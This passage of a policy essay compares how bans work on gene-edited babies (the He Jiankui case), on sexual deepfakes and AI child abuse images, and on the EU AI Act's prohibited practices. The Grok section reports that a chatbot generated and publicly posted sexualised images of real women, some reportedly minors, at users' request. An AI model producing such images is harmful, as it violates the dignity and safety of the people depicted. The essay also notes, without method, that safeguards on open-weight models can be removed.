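He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had no medical licence and held stakes in several biotechnology companies. He planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in the children of HIV-positive fathers and HIV-negative mothers. The medical need was slight because clinics can already protect such children by washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, as his own team did.

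Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) gives the official account of how He Jiankui carried out the experiment. In June 2016 he began assembling a team, which included foreigners, and he raised the money himself. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he recruited eight couples using a forged ethics certificate. China did not let people with HIV use assisted reproduction, so he had other people take the blood tests in the volunteers' place. One couple withdrew, five did not conceive, and two did. One of the two women gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, and the other later gave birth to a third gene-edited baby.

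Many of the people who should have stopped He Jiankui did not know what he was doing. The court found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The hospital named in the ethics approval denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged. Even the volunteers may not have understood the trial, because their consent form called it "AIDS Vaccine Research". They still had strong reasons to join, because the trial gave them fertility treatment that the rules denied them, with payments and care worth about $40,000, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* reports.

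The editing seems to have gone badly. Some people are born with a CCR5 gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA, which makes them highly resistant to HIV, and He Jiankui wanted to reproduce this deletion. Chen and colleagues report that neither twin had it, and that the procedure caused unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

### How the secret came out

MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) traces the discovery of the births to a journal's registration rule, not to an inspector. He Jiankui wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires researchers to enter clinical trials in a public register before they submit a paper. On 8 November 2018 he registered his trial retroactively and attached genetic data. A reporter found the entry, and the magazine published the story on 25 November. He Jiankui then announced the births on YouTube. *Nature*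 cancelled its review the next day, and a reviewer for the medical journal *JAMA* said that *JAMA* also rejected the paper.

Many scientists had known for months or years. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, said he told He Jiankui early on that the idea "was nuts" and heard no more about it. Stephen Quake of Stanford reportedly advised him to try submitting to *Nature*. None of them alerted the public, and neither did the couples, including the one that withdrew.

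This case is the closest thing to a real test of the assumption, used earlier for cloning, that each participant has a 5 per cent chance of going to a journalist or the police. Eight couples and a team of ten make 26 people. At 5 per cent each, all 26 would keep quiet about a quarter of the time, so his success in hiding the project was lucky but not astonishing. Scientists abroad also knew, which makes the silence more surprising and suggests that 5 per cent may be too high for people who have only heard about a project.

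He Jiankui's desire for fame did more to expose him than any regulator did. A clinic that quietly edited embryos for paying clients would have no reason to register a trial or write a paper, though it would have to tell potential clients what it sold.

### The sentence and the new crime

The website of the state-run *People's Daily* at first called the births a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article as foreign and Chinese scientists condemned the work. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement against it, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The court sentenced one colleague to two years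 and gave another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The authorities also banned He from reproductive medicine for life, MIT Technology Review reported.

The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, a charge that depended on their not being licensed doctors. Zou and colleagues note that breaking the 2003 guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might therefore have been much harder to prosecute. China closed that gap in December 2020 by amending its criminal law to create an offence of "illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos", which makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

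While the law became stricter, scientific bodies began to describe the ban as temporary. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Year After the "CRISPR Babies" Bombshell* records a March 2019 call in *Nature* for a moratorium, signed by 18 authors, including two leading developers of CRISPR. But in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Chinese ethical guidelines of 2024 also call clinical research "currently" irresponsible and set out the conditions under which officials might consider it. South Africa's guidelines, issued the same year, were more encouraging in tone than other countries'. In the terms Herzog and Parson used for cloning, the scientists' case against editing is mostly risk management, which makes the ban harder to defend if the risks decline.

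### Start-ups and a proposed ten-year moratorium

Several American companies now want to edit embryos commercially. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Origo. Companies in the field claim that editing could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics as firms that want to use the technology in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

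NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes early-stage work at Origin's laboratory in New York. Couples with inherited disorders in their families have donated embryos, and Origin's scientists take stem cells from the embryos to test which editing molecules can correct the genetic faults. Tie argues that editing could spare future generations diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis.

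Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, but privately funded laboratory editing is legal in most states. The companies can therefore develop everything except the last step. Capron warned against this arrangement for cloning, predicting that lawful laboratory work would lead to babies. He was wrong about cloning, but his prediction fits editing better. The first edited babies came three years after the first edited human embryos, and He Jiankui said he had practised on more than 300 embryos, as well as on mice and monkeys.

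In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. One of the three, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), said the reasons were a lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases where editing would be useful, and the absence of ethical agreement. BioNews noted that the call has no legal force. In November ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call in response to news of the companies, and rejected the claim that "the technology is ready".

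Most of these organisations' members treat patients who are already born, so they have little to lose from a moratorium on editing embryos, and another scandal could do them considerable harm. In 2018 the gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov feared that He Jiankui's work would overshadow ten years of progress in treating existing disease. The biotechnology industry had a similar incentive to accept the cloning moratorium in 1997.

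He Jiankui had left prison by April 2022. He has resumed gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by Greely.

### What differed from cloning

The biggest difference from cloning was demand. A poll of 4,700 Chinese people that He Jiankui commissioned found that more than 60 per cent favoured legalising gene-edited children to treat or prevent disease. He had an interest in the result, but Pew Research Center polls found similar support for gene editing among Americans. By contrast, about 9 per cent of Americans find human cloning acceptable. The Scientist reported that fertility clinics asked He Jiankui for advice after the births.

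The medical demand may be smaller than the polls suggest. Clinics can already test several embryos for an inherited disease and implant a healthy one, so only the rare couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo would need editing. Parents who want cleverer or stronger children would be a much bigger market, and people at a June 2025 meeting near Berkeley on the genetic modification of embryos were openly interested in that. But nearly 70 per cent of Chinese people did not support editing for non-medical purposes such as raising IQ, according to a 2019 Sun Yat-sen University report cited by Chen and colleagues. The university had also carried out He Jiankui's poll.

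Gene-edited babies also provoked less revulsion than cloning. Nearly all scientists condemned He Jiankui, but many of them objected to his secrecy, his poor data and his timing more than to the goal. Howard Bauchner, then editor of *JAMA*, said of embryo editing, "I think it should move ahead", a view that hardly any leading scientist expresses about cloning people.

The other two conditions were much the same. An edited embryo, like a cloned one, has to be transferred to a uterus, and a law can forbid that step. Proof may be harder, though. A clone's DNA matches another person's, but a routine test might not reveal that a disease gene was corrected, because the corrected gene has the sequence most people have. Both techniques also depend on fertility clinics, but the clinics didn't stop He Jiankui because he deceived their staff.

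Editing was also far easier to attempt. Seven couples stayed in the trial and two had children. At that rate, by the formula used for the monkeys, three women would give a better than even chance of a birth and nine a 95 per cent chance, compared with seven and 30 for cloning at the best-known macaque rate. Seven couples are too few for a reliable estimate, and a birth doesn't mean the editing worked. When cloning fails, the pregnancy usually fails too, but a badly edited embryo can still become a baby, and the harm may appear only years later. Editing is therefore easy to do recklessly, even if nobody can yet do it well.

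### How much one case can prove

The strictness of the law does not seem to explain why the ban on editing was broken and the ban on cloning was not. In 2003 China restricted both through similarly weak guidelines that applied in the same clinics, but only the rule on editing was broken. The edited babies were also born in a country with a policy against them, while the 26 countries in the survey without a clear policy have had none. Where it happened seems to have depended on skill, money and ambition.

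Gene editing differed from cloning in demand, difficulty and the revulsion it provoked, and one case cannot show which difference mattered most. It also cannot show whether a criminal ban would have worked, because China had no criminal statute against it. He Jiankui may have expected praise, since the state had rewarded him for scientific firsts before, and a clear threat of prison might have stopped him.

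The years since are weak evidence that punishment works. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. But if breaches happened at random about once every six years, roughly the time between the arrival of CRISPR and the birth of the twins, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing none in the following eight years. The new law may have deterred people, but the disgrace, the medical risk or chance could explain the lack of confirmed births just as well.

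The ban survived being broken because each edited child requires another round of eggs, laboratory work and pregnancy. He Jiankui's work produced three children but gave nobody else an easy way to produce more. Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that edited genes entering the human gene pool would have irreversible effects, and the three children may pass theirs on. But a parent passes a given copy of a gene to half of their children on average, so in families with two children the number of altered copies would, on average, stay the same. A company selling the procedure for $5,000 would test the ban much more, because it could repeat the violation with every customer.

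## Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that depicts an identifiable person naked or having sex. Sexual deepfakes disgust most people, much as cloning does, and a law can define the offence almost as precisely as it can define implanting a cloned embryo. The big difference is that more people want to make deepfakes, and making them is far easier. He Jiankui needed a laboratory, a clinic and a team of ten to produce three gene-edited babies, but anyone with a phone and a photograph of a classmate can make a fake nude in minutes.

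### How people make the images

People used to fake nudes by hand with photo-editing software, which took skill and time, but AI removed the need for both. One common method is a "nudify" service, an app or website that uses a model to redraw an uploaded photograph of a clothed person without clothes. General image tools and chatbots can produce similar pictures if the company running them has not blocked such requests. Users can also run an open-weight image model on their own computer, where no company sees the request and they can strip out the safeguards.

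Some offenders use AI to make child abuse images from a photograph of a real child, who is then a victim like any adult in a deepfake. Others generate images of a child who does not exist. Police may waste time searching for that child, and legislators fear that the images make abuse seem normal.

A nudify app's developer, an app store and usually a payment company could stop an offender who uses the app, and the company that runs a chatbot could stop one who uses the chatbot. An offender who runs an open-weight model at home needs nobody else once he has downloaded it. Unlike a cloner, he has no accomplices who could inform on him, and he is usually exposed only if he shares the picture.

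### Demand and the Grok affair

Good figures on demand for sexual deepfakes are scarce. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), an article on a French news site, says the technology has been spreading since 2017 and that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. It gives no source for that number, and downloads are not the same as users. Even if the figure were a hundred times too high, there would still have been millions of downloads, compared with the roughly 2,000 American customers estimated earlier for human cloning.

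The worst known episode involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the result publicly. Entrevue reports, again without citing a source, that Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual sexual images, some of them of minors. In January X limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

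X could change Grok's behaviour for all its users at once because the company runs the model itself. A company's choices can also greatly affect how many of these images people make. Nudify apps had been around for years, but Grok offered the same ability to a very large audience at no extra cost, on the platform where the photographs were posted.

### Revulsion without restraint

Condemnation has been nearly universal. Authorities from 61 jurisdictions issued a joint warning about tools that make realistic images of identifiable people without consent, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions*. Minnesota's Senate voted unanimously for the state's 2026 nudification ban, and only one House member did not support it, as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. xAI sued to block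 the law but did not defend the practice, saying it already forbade users to make such images.

Shared revulsion helped stop cloning because the few people able to clone a human felt it too. Almost anyone can make a sexual deepfake, so a small minority who feel no disgust, or act despite it, can keep the practice going. If one American adult in a hundred were willing to make one, that would be about 2.5 million people. Many of the people who make these images are probably teenagers or acquaintances of the victim, acting on impulse.

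The harm from each image falls mainly on the person it shows. It can be severe and lasting, and copies may stay online for years. It can also affect public life. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and have a "silencing effect" that limits their part in democracy. Entrevue cites a study by the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. A single breach by a supplier does much more harm than one by a user, because releasing a model made for this purpose makes further images easier to produce, while making one image does not.

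### The European Union's ban on tools

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the EU's ban, thought the European Commission had done too little about these images with its existing powers. He told Entrevue that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Outrage over Grok gave the idea momentum, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Parliament and the member states had agreed on a ban by May 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

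The ban is an addition to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which already listed several prohibited practices. The new text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates

- realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent"; or
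- child sexual abuse material, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it, unless national law gives the maker a defence.

Taken alone, this wording would ban almost every capable image generator, since most can produce such images if someone removes the safeguards. A further paragraph therefore limits the ban on supply to two cases. The first is a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as a nudify app. The second is a system that can produce the material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification by the user, and whose provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. The ban on use applies only to people who use a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental results do not count.

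The regulation's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, lists safeguards such as removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and acting on reports of abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the forbidden output unlikely. The Irish law firm William Fry infers in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to meet this test. On that reading, xAI's statement that it prohibits such images would not be enough in Europe, and the company would also have to show that its technical blocks worked.

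This rule falls between an application ban and a capability ban. William Fry notes that capability alone does not break it, and the preamble explicitly lets companies develop systems able to make such images, but they may not sell them without safeguards. Capron wanted the law to cover the making of embryos as well as their implantation, and the EU has similarly extended its law from the images to the tools that make them. However, it regulates those tools only at the point of sale and does not try to forbid the underlying research.

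The ban also leaves out some pictures that many people would find degrading. It covers sexual activity, the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, but not partly nude pictures that show none of these. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis, so this ban would not have covered them. It also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. These limits make the offence easier for a court to identify, but they let a provider offer a tool that removes most of a person's clothing.

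The AI Act leaves a larger gap for private users, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users, according to William Fry. A man who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home therefore falls mostly under national criminal law. The EU has been working towards rules that would require member states to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes by 2027, according to Digital Watch's *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices*.

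The gap is widest where the private user has altered an open-weight model. If the developer released it with reasonable safeguards, and removing them took significant technical work, the developer has probably not broken the ban. The AI Act does not apply to the private user either. The ban does cover anyone who publishes the altered model for others to use, because that person is supplying a tool made for producing such images, but the authorities would have to find them to enforce it. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but making a convincing fake photograph doesn't require the latest model.

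### American and British laws

The United States has a federal law against publishing these images, but none of comparable scope against the tools that make them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-made fakes. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

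The same law requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces these requirements. The deadline helps victims, but a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon, long before 48 hours have passed. When the European ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough".

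Minnesota went further than Congress by banning services that make fake nudes of identifiable people. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, applies to website operators and software developers. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, describes the test as whether the new picture has a realistic intimate part that the original did not show. The law also forbids advertising such products, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026). Reports differ on the penalties, with CBS News describing a civil penalty of up to $500,000 and FOX 9 describing damages of at least $500,000 for each unlawful access.

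Britain focused on tools for making child abuse images. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating such material. The bill proposed a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because the offence includes possession, it can apply to an altered model on a private computer even if police find no finished images. It does not cover the misuse of an ordinary image model unless the user has adapted it for that purpose.

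| Law | What it forbids | Who is liable | Where authorities can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU addition to the AI Act, applying from 2 December 2026 | Supplying a tool that is meant for the images or lacks adequate safeguards; using any AI tool to make them | Providers, and users acting professionally | Tool makers; app stores, search engines and social networks through a separate law |
| Minnesota's nudification law, 2026 | Offering or advertising a tool that makes fake nudes | Website operators, developers and advertisers | Companies that serve people in the state |
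| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing the image, or failing to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Publishers and platforms | Platforms that host users' posts |
| British offence, introduced in Parliament in February 2025 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator made for child abuse images | Anyone | Suppliers, and computers that police search |

None of the four laws explicitly imposes duties on payment companies. These companies could still matter a great deal, since a nudify site that cannot take cards loses many impulsive customers, but a small operator can switch to cryptocurrency.

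### First results

Evidence on enforcement is thin because Europe's ban was only a day old when William Fry published its briefing. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that on 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether nudify apps were available through their services, whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women, and what they did to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It sent the requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Axadle points out that such requests can lead to investigations and fines but do not mean that a company has broken the law.

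Starting with the stores and search engines makes sense. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people find these apps, and that people also find them through search engines. Many operators are probably outside the EU and hard to identify, whereas Apple and Google have offices, lawyers and a lot to lose. They are the closest equivalent here to fertility clinics in cloning. But a cloner needs a clinic to carry out the implantation, while a customer who knows a tool's web address doesn't need an app store, which only makes the tool easier to find.

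National authorities and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X, and some other systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. When a national authority asks it to act on a system in its remit, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on applying the ban were open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final official advice on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

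Fines under the AI Act ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky's 2026 newsletter *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of trading. An order to take the product off the market would do more damage, though the owner could relaunch it under another name. Companies like xAI and Google, whose general tools reach far more people, have a much stronger incentive to comply because they face the larger fines.

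xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026 over the first US ban on these tools, and two days later it asked for an emergency order against the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. On 4 September he also refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed the same day. His main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had not shown irreparable harm, so he did not settle whether the law violates free speech. On 2 October, after the law had been in effect for two months, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

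### Objections to the bans

xAI calls the Minnesota law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression". Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and disgust alone does not save such a law. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made child pornography that was not obscene and involved no real children. Sexual deepfakes of real people are easier to prohibit, because someone identifiable suffers, but a law against a tool may also block pictures that harm nobody. An artist's nude of an imaginary person is an obvious example.

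The EU wrote these exceptions into the scope of its ban. According to the preamble, the ban does not cover nudes that show no identifiable person, unrealistic art, pictures to which the person has consented, medical uses, or apps that let shoppers try on clothes. A service meant to make intimate pictures of consenting adults is still allowed, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture. These exceptions are a sensible reply to most of the free-speech objection, but they would not necessarily satisfy an American court, which could ask why the state did not simply punish the people who make or publish the fakes.

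AlgorithmWatch supports the European ban but warned in April 2026, before the final text, that careless drafting could catch legitimate uses. General-purpose image tools are the hardest case, because their makers don't want this material but can't stop every attempt to get it. The second part of the EU's test requires these makers to have adequate safeguards. That duty will become stricter as methods improve, without new legislation, but companies can't know in advance exactly what will count as adequate. A small developer may struggle more than Google to prove that its safeguards match the state of the art.

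This looseness is the main reason the offence is less clear than cloning. A court can judge a finished image much as it would judge an implanted embryo, by asking whether it shows a real person's intimate parts and whether that person agreed. Judging a safeguard is less simple, because regulators would have to decide how many successful attempts to get round a filter, out of how many thousand, make the result "reproducible".

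Safety testing is also difficult, because a tester may have to try to produce child abuse images to learn whether a model can make them, and doing so could itself be a crime. Under the preamble to the EU's ban, the exception for lawful conduct includes testing whether a system complies. But the exception depends on a defence in national law, so testers may be protected in some member states and not others. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests under safeguards. Testing with adult images is easier, since testers can use photographs of colleagues who have agreed.

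### How much a ban could reduce

Philipp Hacker, a professor of digital law at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the EU's ban will make this content harder to create and should make large companies think more about preventing abuse. These aims are modest and probably realistic. A ban on deepfakes can succeed by reducing the number of victims, even if thousands of offences still happen.

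The reduction depends on how many offenders use routes that the authorities can close, and how many of those offenders give up when a route closes. If 80 per cent of users found their tools through app stores, search engines and large chatbots, and half of those users stopped when those routes closed, the number of users would fall by 40 per cent. The 80 per cent and the half are assumptions. The people most likely to stop are impulsive, such as a pupil who would not bother to install a model at home. They may account for a large share of the victims, because each of them targets somebody they know.

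The number of images could fall much less than the number of people making them. If a tenth of users ran their own models and made half of all the images, closing every app and website would at most halve the total. Authorities should therefore count victims as well as images. To find out whether the European ban is working, they would need download and web traffic figures for known nudify services before and after 2 December 2026, preferably with the same figures for countries without a ban. The traffic figures would also have to include replacement sites, because otherwise a service that changed its name would appear to have closed.

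A tool ban will probably do least against child abuse images, because the people who seek them already commit serious crimes and have strong reasons to work in private. App stores and chatbot companies can do little about someone who keeps an altered model on an encrypted drive. Criminal law gives the police more options. An offence of possessing the tool, such as the British one, lets them charge a person whose computer they have searched for another reason, but they need that other reason to search.

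## The AI practices prohibited by the European Union

The EU's ban on tools for making fake nudes joined a list of prohibitions that was already in force. Article 5 of the AI Act is probably the fullest set of application bans that any large jurisdiction has adopted. It began with eight practices, and its authors chose them for what they do to people, whatever technology is involved. The Act forbids companies and public bodies to use AI that

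- manipulates people by subliminal or deceptive means and is likely to cause them significant harm;
- exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result;
- scores people on their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unfair treatment (social scoring);
- predicts that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person;
- builds face-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
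- infers the emotions of workers, pupils or students;
- sorts individuals by biometric data (measurements of the body or its movements) to infer their race, politics, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation; or
- identifies people at a distance, in real time and in public places, for law enforcement.

Supplying such a system is also illegal, except for live identification for the police, where the ban covers only use. Developers may research and test any of these systems in the laboratory before sale. The European Commission proposed only about half the list in 2021. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the bans on face databases, emotion recognition, biometric sorting and individual crime prediction came later, and credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights.

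The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the eight bans in more than 130 pages of guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they contain dozens of paired examples in which the same software is lawful in one case and forbidden in another.

### Social scoring

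The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A system breaks the ban if its score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The score need not be the only cause, but it must play a sufficiently important part in the decision.

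Two insurers could score customers' behaviour with the same AI program, and one could break the ban on social scoring while the other complies. An insurer breaks the ban if it obtains a customer's spending records from a bank and uses AI to set the price of life insurance from them, because the records have nothing to do with eligibility for the policy. If a device in a car shows that the driver speeds, an insurer may use AI to raise the price of motor insurance, provided the increase is proportionate.

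The ban on social scoring also applies to public agencies. A welfare office may estimate the risk of fraud from data relevant to a benefit, but not from a spouse's nationality or the lack of an internet connection. A town may not rate residents as untrustworthy for returning library books late and then withdraw their benefits. Lenders may still use ordinary credit scoring if they rely on income, debts and similar facts and follow consumer law. The ban also doesn't cover passengers' ratings of drivers, unless a company combines them with other data to score people.

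No physical test can identify a forbidden score the way a DNA test identifies a clone. An inspector would need to know where the data came from and what happened to the people scored. The Commission makes this easier by requiring companies and agencies to show, when inspected, that their data was relevant and the treatment proportionate.

### Emotions at work and in schools

EU law forbids AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, trainees and volunteers. Shops and advertisers may still use AI to infer their customers' emotions, subject to other laws. A call centre, for example, may use software to detect anger in a caller's voice and alert staff, but not to track the anger of the employee who answers.

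The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. Emotion recognition is unreliable, since people show feelings differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a weak position to refuse it. Only the second reason explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools, because emotion recognition is no more reliable when a shop uses it on customers.

The ban on emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data. An employer may therefore use software that judges the tone of written text, but not software that judges mood from the way someone types. Detecting a smile does not count as inferring an emotion. The Commission says a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but software that concluded they were happy would be recognising emotions. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so employers may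 use alarms that warn tired pilots or drivers.

Employers and schools may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. Using emotion recognition for treatment requires a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer could measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but could not screen office staff for burnout. The Commission also allows emotion recognition in staff training if the personnel department never sees the results and they don't affect the person's job, though an inspector would struggle to confirm that no manager had seen them.

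A company that sells a general-purpose system able to recognise emotions may not know where its customers use it. The Commission accepts that such a company may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions, although the company must act if it learns of a violation. Makers of image generators have a much heavier duty, as they need technical safeguards against fake nudes. A filter can recognise a naked body in a picture but cannot easily tell whether a recorded voice belongs to a customer or an employee.

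### Databases of faces

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database of known faces. Article 5 forbids supplying or using AI that creates or expands such a database by "untargeted scraping", which means automatically copying faces from the internet or security camera footage without looking for a particular person. The Commission gives the example of a company that copies pictures from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, turns each face into numbers and lets customers search for a match. The description fits Clearview AI, an American company, though the Commission does not name it.

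Collecting pictures of one wanted criminal, or of a group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore outside the ban. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has pictures of everybody, because the Commission looks at the end result. A developer may collect large numbers of face pictures to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, since the model does not identify real people.

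This last permission is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines, where the Commission says it is enough that a database *can* be used for face recognition, even if it has other purposes. Almost any large, well-organised collection of faces could be used that way. A developer who keeps the pictures after training may therefore be able to turn them into a forbidden database just by using them differently, and an inspector would have to find out what the developer does with them.

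The ban does not cover databases built before it took effect unless someone expands them by untargeted scraping, although data protection law still applies to them. The Commission considers that data protection law already gave companies no valid basis for such scraping. Article 5 mainly adds a way to act against whoever supplies the scraping tool. Of the four bans examined here, a single breach of this one does the most harm, because a stolen or copied database of faces can remain searchable for years, while an employer can switch off emotion-recognition software.

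### Live face recognition by police

The ban on live identification applies only when police, or others acting on their behalf, use AI to identify people at a distance, without those people's active involvement, in real time and in a place open to the public. It covers recognition by voice or gait as well as by face.

Removing any one element takes a use outside the ban. The ban applies if police scan people's faces as they enter a concert, but not if they run the recorded video through the same system after an incident. Passport gates are outside it because travellers present themselves to the camera and border crossings do not count as public places. A shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf is not enforcing the law for the police, so only other rules apply, such as data protection law. The Act does not define how long a delay must be before identification stops being "real-time",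 but the Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place.

Even where every element is present, police may use live identification if it is strictly necessary to

- find victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; or
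- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed categories of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The categories range from murder and terrorism to environmental crime. An exception applies only if a member state passes a law permitting it, and a state can choose to permit none. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and, as a rule, get prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. They must also notify regulators of each use.

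In the Commission's example of a city festival, police may not compare everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist in the hope of catching wanted criminals. They may use the cameras if they have a photograph of a particular person wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will attend. The two operations would feel identical to other visitors, since the system scans their faces either way, but the reason for the search and the permission for it differ.

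### Inspecting employers, schools and police

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks product safety, enforce most of Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the arrangements "highly fragmented and decentralized". The authorities can start a case themselves or respond to a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain.

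| Ban | Who could break it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Public agencies, insurers, lenders | People refused a benefit or contract, if they learn that a score played a part |
| Emotion recognition | Employers and schools | Staff, students, parents, trade unions |
| Face databases | Companies that scrape or sell | People who find their own pictures, former employees, customers |
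| Live identification | Police forces and bodies acting for them | Judges, regulators, officers, defence lawyers |

Software vendors are more like the fertility clinics that a cloner needs than employers are. There are far fewer vendors than employers, they have to advertise, and an order against one can affect all its customers. The EU has millions of employers, and they need no licence to install software. An employer who uses banned emotion-recognition software is also the offender, whereas a clinic is often a third party that can refuse to help.

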